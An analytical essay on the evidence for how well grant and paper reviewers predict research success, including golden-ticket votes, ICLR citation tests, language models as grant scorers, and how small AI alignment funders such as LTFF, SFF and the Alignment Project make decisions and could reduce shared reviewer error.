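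Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program one such vote since 2017, according to Wang. In the US, NSF's technology directorate outlined a similar vote in 2023, and the agency is seeking money for trials in its 2027 budget. Neither funder's experience yet shows whether reviewers pick better research with these votes. The published study of Villum's scheme used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees saw risk, and NSF's proposal included no evaluation of results.

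Reviewers would have many chances to use a ticket. In the Swiss votes that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) received a score above the funding line from at least one reviewer.

### A test on 10,625 rejected papers

A September 2026 study by Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang wanted to find which papers the conference should have added if it had room for a few more. He ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules, took the top of each list, and compared their citations over the next two years, measured as a percentile among papers submitted that year.

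Suppose three rejected papers received these scores:

- Paper A: 6, 6 and 5
- Paper B: 8, 4 and 3
- Paper C: 6, 6 and 1

Ranking by panel mean puts A first, while ranking by the highest single score puts B first. Wang's measure of lone support also puts B first, because it uses the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the panel mean and the number of reviewers. Ranking by variance puts C first because its scores are the most spread out, although the reviewer who differed from the rest gave it a low score.

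The table compares each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers. Each rule adds 10% to the number of papers accepted that year.

| Rule | Citation percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel mean | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Variance of scores | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers chosen by panel mean ended up 7.75 percentile points above those chosen by lone support, with an interval of 4.35 to 11.09. Lone support was equivalent to a lottery by Wang's standard, which requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie within 5 points of zero, except when there was room for only 5% more papers. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but the intervals in the table don't depend on the margin. They make it unlikely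 that lone support beats a lottery by much more than a point.

Wang also made a comparison that is easier to interpret, pairing papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and the same panel mean. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the usual bar for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with such a reviewer were 0.17 points ahead, with an interval of −2.60 to 2.76. One enthusiastic reviewer's score seems to add little or nothing to the forecast once the average is known.

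However, the 7.75 points probably overstate what a funder would lose by using golden tickets. Lone-support ranking orders papers by the gap between one supporter and the rest of the panel, so it can pick a paper with scores of 6, 2 and 2. A reviewer with only one ticket would presumably spend it on a proposal they thought was excellent. That is closer to ranking by highest score, which did only about a point worse than the panel mean. Ranking by highest score did well because papers with a very high score tend to have high averages too. When Wang adjusted for the average, the method's advantage over a lottery disappeared.

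Wang could verify citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about the rest, such as giving them all the lowest percentile, panel-mean ranking stayed 5 to 10 points above a lottery and lone support stayed slightly below it. The conclusion could change if the unverified papers include the ones that lone supporters were right about, and Wang's worst-case calculations can't rule this out.

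The study also measures average citations, while people who favor golden tickets hope to find rare breakthroughs. No reviewer in the data used a ticket, so the study can't capture what a reviewer knows but doesn't put into a score. Villum's records could provide a better test if someone tracked the proposals that reviewers rescued and compared them with others that narrowly missed funding.

A funder with a little extra money would do well to start with the next proposals on the list rather than choose by lottery, because the average score was informative even among rejected papers.

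### Disagreement as a signal

Some researchers think funders should look for proposals that divide reviewers, whether the dissenter is a supporter or a critic. In Wang's data, ranking by variance did 3.0 points better than ranking by lone support but 4.7 points worse than ranking by the panel mean. Wang treats the variance results as exploratory, and they changed a lot from year to year. In an earlier study of the same conference, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that papers with more reviewer disagreement received more citations, even among rejected papers. The two results are compatible, because disagreement can help predict how a paper will do and still be a worse guide than the average score.

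There is less evidence from grants. Wang reports that Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations in 227 funded biomedical grants. Proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubtful ones had probably not been funded, so the study had little chance of finding an effect.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology, where individual program directors read the reviews and then decide for themselves which proposals to fund. The directors tended to favor proposals that reviewers disagreed about and proposals that reviewers called creative. Wang reports that this did not significantly reduce short-term project performance.

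This study comes closest to showing that someone can use reviewers' disagreement well, but its evidence is limited. It found no significant short-term loss from the directors' choices, which isn't evidence of a benefit, and short-term results are a poor test of unusual projects. It also didn't compare their choices with what another rule would have picked for the same money. Still, the directors had an advantage over any formula because they could read why the reviewers disagreed. They could fund a project that one reviewer had marked down for being strange and reject one with a fatal flaw, even if the scores were identical. A golden ticket gives this power to a panel member, who might use it to favor a friend among the applicants.

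### Ideas scored before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well reviewers judge ideas before anyone has tried them, which none of the conference studies show. They had researchers carry out 43 ideas that reviewers had already scored. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models.

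Each of 43 researchers chose preferred topics and received a randomly chosen idea on one of them. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea. There was no funding line, so the researchers also carried out ideas that had scored badly. In this respect the study resembles the test of NIH panels that Lindner and Nakamura wanted.

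Overall scores before and after the work correlated at 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. For the AI ideas, how exciting reviewers found the idea correlated at −0.32 with how exciting they found the finished paper.

These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few ideas. The 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas and from −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas. Noise in the scores also pulls the correlations toward zero. If the average scores had a reliability of 0.5 both before and after, even a perfect forecast of a project's quality would produce a correlation of only 0.5. The results are therefore consistent with either a useless panel or a moderately good one, though they make a very good one unlikely.

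The comparison between the AI and human ideas is more informative. Before the research was done, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. The final gap in favor of the human ideas could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell further, and the difference between the two drops was statistically significant. Overrating the AI ideas was an error that reviewers generally shared.

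Reviewers' comments suggest why. When they read an idea, they often assumed the method would work, and one wrote that the paper's value depended entirely on the experiments. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the AI ideas were also too ambitious to complete in three months. For example, reviewers liked a plan to have native speakers of many languages judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out had to use automatic scoring instead. But Si and colleagues still found the gap when they left out the six ideas changed in this way.

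Grant panels have some advantages over these reviewers because they see a budget and usually know who will do the work. In this study, strangers carried out the ideas. The study also measured success by another set of reviews, so it shows whether early opinions matched later ones, not whether the work proved useful. Prompting ideas are quick to test, so the results may not carry over to projects that take years.

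### Language models as grant reviewers

Language models could review proposals far more cheaply than people. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. The researchers ran the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, ten times on each application with differently worded instructions and averaged the scores.

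| Scores compared | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Model and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Model and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Model and the average of the panel members | 0.17 |
| Model and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

By this measure, the model was slightly worse than one more human reviewer. Given two applications, it would pick the one that reviewers preferred about 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It agreed less well with panel members, who scored only applications that had passed the first stage. The panel members' agreement with each other is hard to interpret because they had all seen the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

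Sandström and Thelwall had tried something similar on 142 of the Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average. The highest correlation was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.62 between two expert panels on the 26 applications that both had scored. Gemma's correlation was 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries, and fell to 0.24 with the full text. This suggests that its scores reflected the kinds of topics and methods that experts tend to like, rather than an assessment of whether the plan would work.

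Both studies used models small enough to run on a funder's own computers, because applications are confidential. The models in the UK study also received only two sections of each application. Larger models given the full text might match experts' judgments more closely.

But even close agreement wouldn't show that a model can predict results. Wennerås and Wold found that men and applicants with ties to the committee received a bonus in the Swedish scores, so a model that reproduced those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bonuses too.

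Suppose reviewers' scores correlate with later citations at 0.2, the rough estimate for NIH's full range of applications. If a model's scores correlate with the reviewers' at 0.26 and contain no other information that predicts citations, they would correlate with citations at about 0.05 (0.26 × 0.2). But a model could also disagree with reviewers often because it predicts citations better than they do. Neither study can distinguish these cases, because neither tracked what the research produced. To find out, a funder could have a model score old proposals and compare the scores with the projects' results, as long as the model's training data didn't include those results.

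Thelwall and colleagues mention one study in which older machine learning methods did well at predicting several measures of project success at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory. The study didn't compare the predictions with expert scores, so it doesn't show whether the methods would have predicted success better than a panel.

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses language models to find weak applications. Two people quickly check those with the lowest scores, and the foundation rejects an application at this stage only if both agree that it is weak. Sandström and Thelwall report that this has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed. This use is cautious because people can keep a good proposal that the model scored too low. Replacing a reviewer with the same model on every application would be riskier, because if the model undervalued a certain method, it would do so in every proposal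 that used that method.

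## What the evidence implies for small alignment panels

Funders of AI alignment research choose grants in very different ways. At one fund, a single researcher reads every application, while a British government program puts proposals through two stages of review. No alignment funder seems to have published a comparison of its scores with what the research later achieved, so inferences about these panels rely heavily on evidence from other fields.

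### Who decides at four alignment funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026 after nine years of making small grants, in its last years mostly for work on AI risk. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the launch announcement of its successor, counts more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Very few people made these decisions at any one time. In June 2020 the fund had five managers and held three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), a list of recommended grants, describes the decision method at that time as "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion".

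LTFF later adopted a scoring system that its sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, also uses. According to the sister fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager, the principal investigator, writes an assessment of the application and scores it from −5 to +5. The fund then invites other managers to read the application and the assessment and give their own scores. It approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. LTFF managers said that usually only one or two of them knew a project and its applicants well enough to judge it, and that those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. One manager favored disclosing such conflicts openly and was wary of recusal.

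At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose funders include the investor Jaan Tallinn, six evaluators called recommenders review applications for the main track of the 2026 round, worth $10–20 million. The group's membership changes regularly, according to an SFF statement reproduced by Granted AI, a grant directory. Under SFF's method, the S-Process, each evaluator ranks the projects by priority and each funder chooses how far to defer to each evaluator, as LTFF's outgoing lead explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The S-Process doesn't average scores. If a funder with $6 million defers equally to six evaluators, each in effect directs $1 million, so a project that only one of them supports can still get money.

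The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has the most formal process of the four. Experts called Research Sponsors first judge short expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. They then spend three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel reviews the full applications, and a selection board makes the decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says sponsors stay off the panel "to avoid advocacy bias" and AISI considers conflicts of interest from the sponsors' review onwards. AISI's *How to apply* says each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria. It's unclear how many people score each application.

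The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The independent panel therefore never saw roughly 95% of the rejected applications. The timetable allowed about a week between the deadline and the shortlist, although sponsors could have started on early applications before the deadline. The program is now closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar one in 2026 as unlikely.

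At Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, staff do much of the evaluation. It assigned its forecasting team to evaluate proposals for AI tools that improve decisions. In technical AI safety, staff work includes investigating and writing up grants, processing incoming proposals and interviewing outside experts, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a page from MATS, a research training program that places people there. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the organization moved staff time toward finding gaps in the field. That may well be a better use of their time, but a funder that looks for projects itself has no list of rejected applicants to check its choices against. It is harder to establish from outside how many people score a proposal there, and how Coefficient Giving and SFF treat reviewers who know an applicant.

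### Overlapping roles and one record of disagreement

Some of the overlap between alignment funders is public. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, started Lightcone Commons, a platform that runs the S-Process for several funders at once. Its first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million. LTFF decided to spend up to three-quarters of its last $3.7 million or so under its managers' oversight, mainly through the platform. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers still work part-time, is another of the platform's funders. LTFF's former lead advises the successor fund.

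Lightcone waived its 5% fee on LTFF's money to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied to the announcement that the more important conflict is in choosing who gets the grants, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. That is plausible, but nobody has counted how many recipients have such ties.

The Alignment Project drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its grantees include economists at Yale and MIT, so we can't assume its reviewers know most of the people they judge. There is some overlap between advisers and grantees here too. A UK government press release names Yoshua Bengio as a member of the expert advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, received a grant. But there is no indication that the board scored applications.

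Grantmakers who know each other and have argued for years may still make quite different errors. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes its grantmakers as holding a broad range of views on the dangers of AI. A funder would need to record and compare its grantmakers' judgments to learn whether their errors differ.

The Corrigibility Research Fund has published something close to this. Corrigibility is roughly an AI system's disposition to let people correct it. The fund's only manager is an alignment researcher with no previous grantmaking experience. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager describes reading more than 100 applications in 2026 and then having Claude, an AI model, separately assess 93 of them. The table gives approximate shares of applications, calculated from the published breakdown and the manager's estimate that about 75% weren't promising.

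| Manager's first view | Claude: promising | Claude: not promising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promising | 14% | 11% |
| Not promising | 9% | 66% |

They agreed on about 80% of applications, but two readers who each rejected about three-quarters of them at random would agree on 64%. The actual agreement was a little under halfway from chance to perfect. As the manager points out, rejecting every application would have done about as well.

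This overstates how well two independent experts would agree, because Claude worked from a draft of the manager's methods and could see some of the manager's replies to applicants. The more useful result is that after rereading the disputed cases, the manager switched to Claude's view on about 13% of all applications. One expert's verdict on a proposal can easily change on rereading, at least when someone points out a reason.

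Nuño Sempere has reviewed how some of LTFF's early grants turned out. A review of funded projects can show whether grantees did what they promised, but not whether the fund turned down better projects.

### What shared error costs

The case for a panel is that its members' errors partly cancel. If *n* reviewers each have an error variance of *E*, and any two of their errors correlate at *r*, the sum of their errors has variance *nE* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rE*. Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of their average:

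*E*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent reviewers has an error variance of *E*/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reviewers the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Four reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 4/2.5, or 1.6 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Three reviewers | Four | Six | Ten | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
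| 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

These correlations are illustrative. Nobody has measured *r* for alignment reviewers, and doing so would require knowing how good the proposals really were. The table shows that when reviewers' errors are highly correlated, hiring more reviewers from the same circle barely helps.

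Shared error also makes a panel look more reliable than it is. In the earlier example, differences in quality contributed a variance of 1 to the scores and reviewers' errors contributed 3. Suppose half of that error variance, 1.5, is shared by all the reviewers, perhaps because they all doubt the same line of research. The ICC treats this shared part as a difference between proposals.

| | Independent errors | Half the error shared |
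| --- | --- | --- |
| ICC of one reviewer | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| ICC of four averaged | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Share of the average's variation that reflects quality | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The scores from the panel with shared errors contain much less information about quality than the other panel's scores, even though its reliability is excellent by the usual standards and the other panel's falls short of good. A small alignment fund whose managers agreed closely could not tell from the agreement alone whether they shared errors.

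Reviewers can also come to share an error during the review process. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. Suppose the investigator gives a proposal 1, and three colleagues would have given it 4, 3 and 4 without seeing the assessment. The average would be 3.0, enough for a grant if the threshold is 2.5. If each colleague instead reads the assessment and moves halfway toward the investigator's score, they give 2.5, 2 and 2.5, the average falls to 2.0, and the fund rejects the proposal. The process would have worked well if the investigator had spotted a fatal flaw, but if the investigator had misunderstood the proposal, three more readers would have done little to correct the mistake.

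An LTFF manager mentioned in the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that the fund often assigned similar applications to the same reviewer. This saves effort and makes comparisons more consistent, but one person's mistaken view of a research agenda can then affect every proposal on it.

The same problem can arise between funders. Suppose a proposal has a 20% chance at each of three funds. If the funds decide independently, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one grant. If all three follow the same evaluators, the chance is still 20%. Lightcone Commons lets each funder choose whom to trust, which should keep it between these two cases. It also shows small applicants' proposals to funders they might never have approached. But if most funders choose the same few evaluators, an applicant whom those evaluators underrate will have few other funders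 to turn to.

### How far the findings carry over

The findings on reliability probably apply best to small alignment panels. Single reviewers were about equally reliable at American and Norwegian funders and at NeurIPS, whose papers overlap with alignment research. Alignment reviewers are unlikely to be much more reliable, and they may be less so because the field has fewer settled standards. For example, the manager of the corrigibility fund thinks that, to a first approximation, nobody ("including me") understands corrigibility.

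The weak link between NIH scores and citations is harder to apply. NIH mostly funds established laboratories that submit preliminary data, while many LTFF grants went to individuals or new projects with little to show yet. Reviewers might forecast even less well when applicants have no track record. But a pool that ranges from serious researchers to obvious scams is easier to sort than one where nearly every applicant runs a competent laboratory.

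The larger difference is what counts as success. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to avoid research that would speed up AI progress and leave less time for safety work. A paper that did so could collect thousands of citations. In Li and Agha's data it would count as a success for the panel, even though it would be among the fund's worst grants. Citations could therefore be a misleading measure of alignment grants, as well as a noisy one.

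The study in which researchers carried out 43 ideas about language models is more relevant to alignment funders, who also judge many ideas before anyone has run an experiment. They should therefore expect some ideas that look good on paper to disappoint, though the study is too small to estimate how many.

### Unfamiliar agendas and known applicants

Evidence from biomedicine is mixed on whether reviewers mark down novelty, and nobody has tested the question in alignment. Alignment funders do at least say they want unusual work. Innovation is one of the Alignment Project's five criteria, and the corrigibility fund's manager was most excited by applications that didn't resemble the others.

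The rules for combining judgments may matter more than reviewers' attitudes. An Alignment Project application has to pass all five criteria. To use invented numbers, suppose a conventional proposal has a 90% chance of passing each one, and the judgments are independent. It then has a 59% chance of passing all five. Suppose an unfamiliar mathematical agenda has the same 90% chance on three criteria but only a 70% chance on each of feasibility and actionability, because reviewers can't see how anyone would use the results. Its chance of passing all five is 36%, even if no reviewer dislikes novelty. Requiring a pass on every criterion is reasonable for a government spending public money, but a funder that wants long shots might let a very high mark on one criterion make up for a doubtful one on another.

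At a one-person fund, the manager's view of the subject matters even more. The corrigibility fund's manager wants research on what an AI system is disposed to do, and thinks it is a mistake to equate corrigibility with controlling a system or with shutting down on command. A fund may define its subject however it likes, but someone with a good idea based on one of those other definitions will need a different funder.

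Known applicants have an advantage at such funds, and the manager admits that who an applicant is is often more informative than the application. The manager calls the result a "streetlamp effect", in which well-known people get more money than they should and the field becomes insular. AI-written applications make this worse. The manager treats obviously AI-written prose as a warning sign because it often comes from people with no real interest in the subject, but regrets that this also hurts capable outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application.

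Li found that reviewers' ties to applicants did slightly more good than harm at NIH. This probably holds in alignment for weak ties, such as having read and used an applicant's work. But her study left out the closest relationships, so it shouldn't reassure funders about reviewers judging friends, housemates or recent coauthors.

Recusal also does more harm at a small fund. If two managers in a team of five step aside, the fund loses 40% of its panel, and very possibly everyone who understands the project. The fund could still ask the recused managers for checkable facts, such as whether the applicant finished an earlier project.

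### Decisions close to the line

The Alignment Project shortlisted about 13% of applications, the same as NIH's recent success rate. If the sponsors' judgments had a reliability of 0.5, which is about what three typical reviewers achieve together in other fields, a second set of equally reliable sponsors would have shortlisted only about 36 of the same 101 applications. The real overlap might be higher if many applications were plainly unsuitable, or lower if only one sponsor read each application. AISI could estimate the overlap with little effort by having a second sponsor assess a random sample of the old applications.

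Suppose a manager's score at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund is typically off by 1.5 points, a modest amount on a scale from −5 to +5. The average of three independent scores is then typically off by about 0.9 points. That is more than the distance between 2.5 and 3, so averages of 2.4 and 2.9 are nearly impossible to tell apart. If the managers' errors correlate at 0.5, the average is typically off by 1.2 points.

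### What small panels do well

For small grants, a large panel can cost more than it's worth. Suppose a careful review takes three hours, an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, and a fund accepts one application in ten. With nine reviewers per application, the reviews behind each grant cost $27,000, more than the corrigibility fund's median request of $25,000. With three reviewers, they cost $9,000, still over a third of that request. NIH's grants are far larger, so the same reviews would cost a much smaller share of each grant.

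Speed also matters. LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, argues that people who can't get money in time may take a safer job or start a PhD. Some projects will then never happen, and no later review of the fund's decisions will count them. In a field that changes as fast as AI, the harm from a six-month delay could easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly better choice.

Funders also disagree about who should sit on these panels. LTFF relied mainly on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research. Its outgoing lead thinks full-time grantmakers rarely develop the deep understanding needed to back promising ideas that have low status. The Transformative AI Fund instead has a full-time head, partly to answer applicants faster. Working researchers probably know more about whether an experiment can work, but they are also more likely to have friends or rivals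 among the applicants and to favor particular theories. Neither fund has data that would settle the question.

Small panels can also pursue aims that citation counts don't measure. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication outside papers and technical posts. It made the grant partly to learn whether such videos could work, and considers it one of its better ones. The corrigibility fund would happily spend $25,000 to move a researcher into alignment permanently, however the project turned out. One success picked by the funder is weak evidence of good judgment, but both grants would make sense even if nobody cited the results.

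### Changes a small fund could afford

The obvious first step is to record scores before reviewers influence each other, because it takes little time. A second manager could score the application, read the principal investigator's assessment, and then score it again. The final decision can still use the second score. The difference between the two scores would show how much the assessment changes reviewers' judgments, which no alignment fund seems to have reported. If two extra readers each spent ten minutes on each of 50 applications, this would take about 17 hours. A commenter on a public grant round, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, proposed something similar because they were concerned that reviewers would anchor on the first comments or on recognizable names.

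Adding one reviewer from outside the network should help more, if reviewers do share errors. If three insiders' errors correlate at 0.5 and an outsider's errors are equally large but independent of theirs, then by the same arithmetic as before, the four are equivalent to 2.3 independent reviewers, compared with 1.6 for four insiders. Even a less accurate outsider would improve the panel more than a fourth insider would, as long as the outsider's typical error is less than twice an insider's.

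If the insiders' errors are independent, a panel that adds a less accurate outsider will be worse than one that adds a fourth insider. The outsider also has to accept the fund's aims, because a statistician who thinks AI risk is nonsense may give every proposal a low score, which wouldn't help the fund choose between them. Suitable outsiders might be an economist for a proposal on incentives or a software verification specialist for one on proofs, preferably from a place where nobody knows the applicants. In the medical school experiment, reviewers further from the topic gave higher scores, so the fund should have the same outsider read every application it is comparing, or adjust the scores to correct for this. Paying one outsider to read only the applications near the funding threshold would cost less, but it would miss proposals that the insiders had all wrongly dismissed.

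A random draw among nearly tied proposals is fair and quick, and it spares managers from choosing between two people they know. It wouldn't noticeably improve the research a fund chooses. At a fund with 50 applications a round, the draw might involve three or four proposals, far too few to measure the effect of a grant. A small fund might reasonably use a draw when its managers can't decide, but it's the least valuable of these changes.

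Following up rejected applicants would do more to expose shared errors. A fund could look up what all its near misses had done two years later and ask someone who didn't know the original decisions to judge their results alongside those of the funded projects. Rejected applicants who did excellent work elsewhere would be worth studying one by one, especially if they had proposed similar projects. The comparison couldn't separate the panel's judgment from the effect of the money, and there would be little work to judge from rejected applicants who left the field. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, which could easily include what became of the people it turned down.

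Small funds will learn slowly from this because they make few grants. The table shows the weakest correlation between scores and results that each fund would have an 80% chance of detecting if every project had a score and a comparable measure of success.

| Funder | Funded projects | Weakest detectable correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTFF, whole history | 820 | 0.10 |
| Alignment Project | 60 | 0.35 |
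| Transformative AI Fund, initial $1 million | About 23 | 0.55 |

The figure for the Transformative AI Fund assumes that its grants are as large as LTFF's were. The NIH figures were roughly 0.075 among funded grants and 0.2 across all applications. Even LTFF's record is less useful than its size suggests, because the fund changed its scoring method along the way and supported projects ranging from research to videos.

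Rare successes make it even harder to tell whether a panel chooses well. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and the occasional great success to justify the rest. If one grant in 50 is such a success, a funder that makes 60 grants has a 30% chance of seeing none, even if its panel is good.

Funders could get around this by pooling their records. Lightcone Commons plans a round roughly every three months and already has several evaluators ranking projects for several funders. If it kept each evaluator's ranking from before they conferred, and checked on every project two years later, funded or not, it could collect more evidence in a few years than any one of these funds could alone. Funders could also see which evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, and avoid relying on several of them at once.
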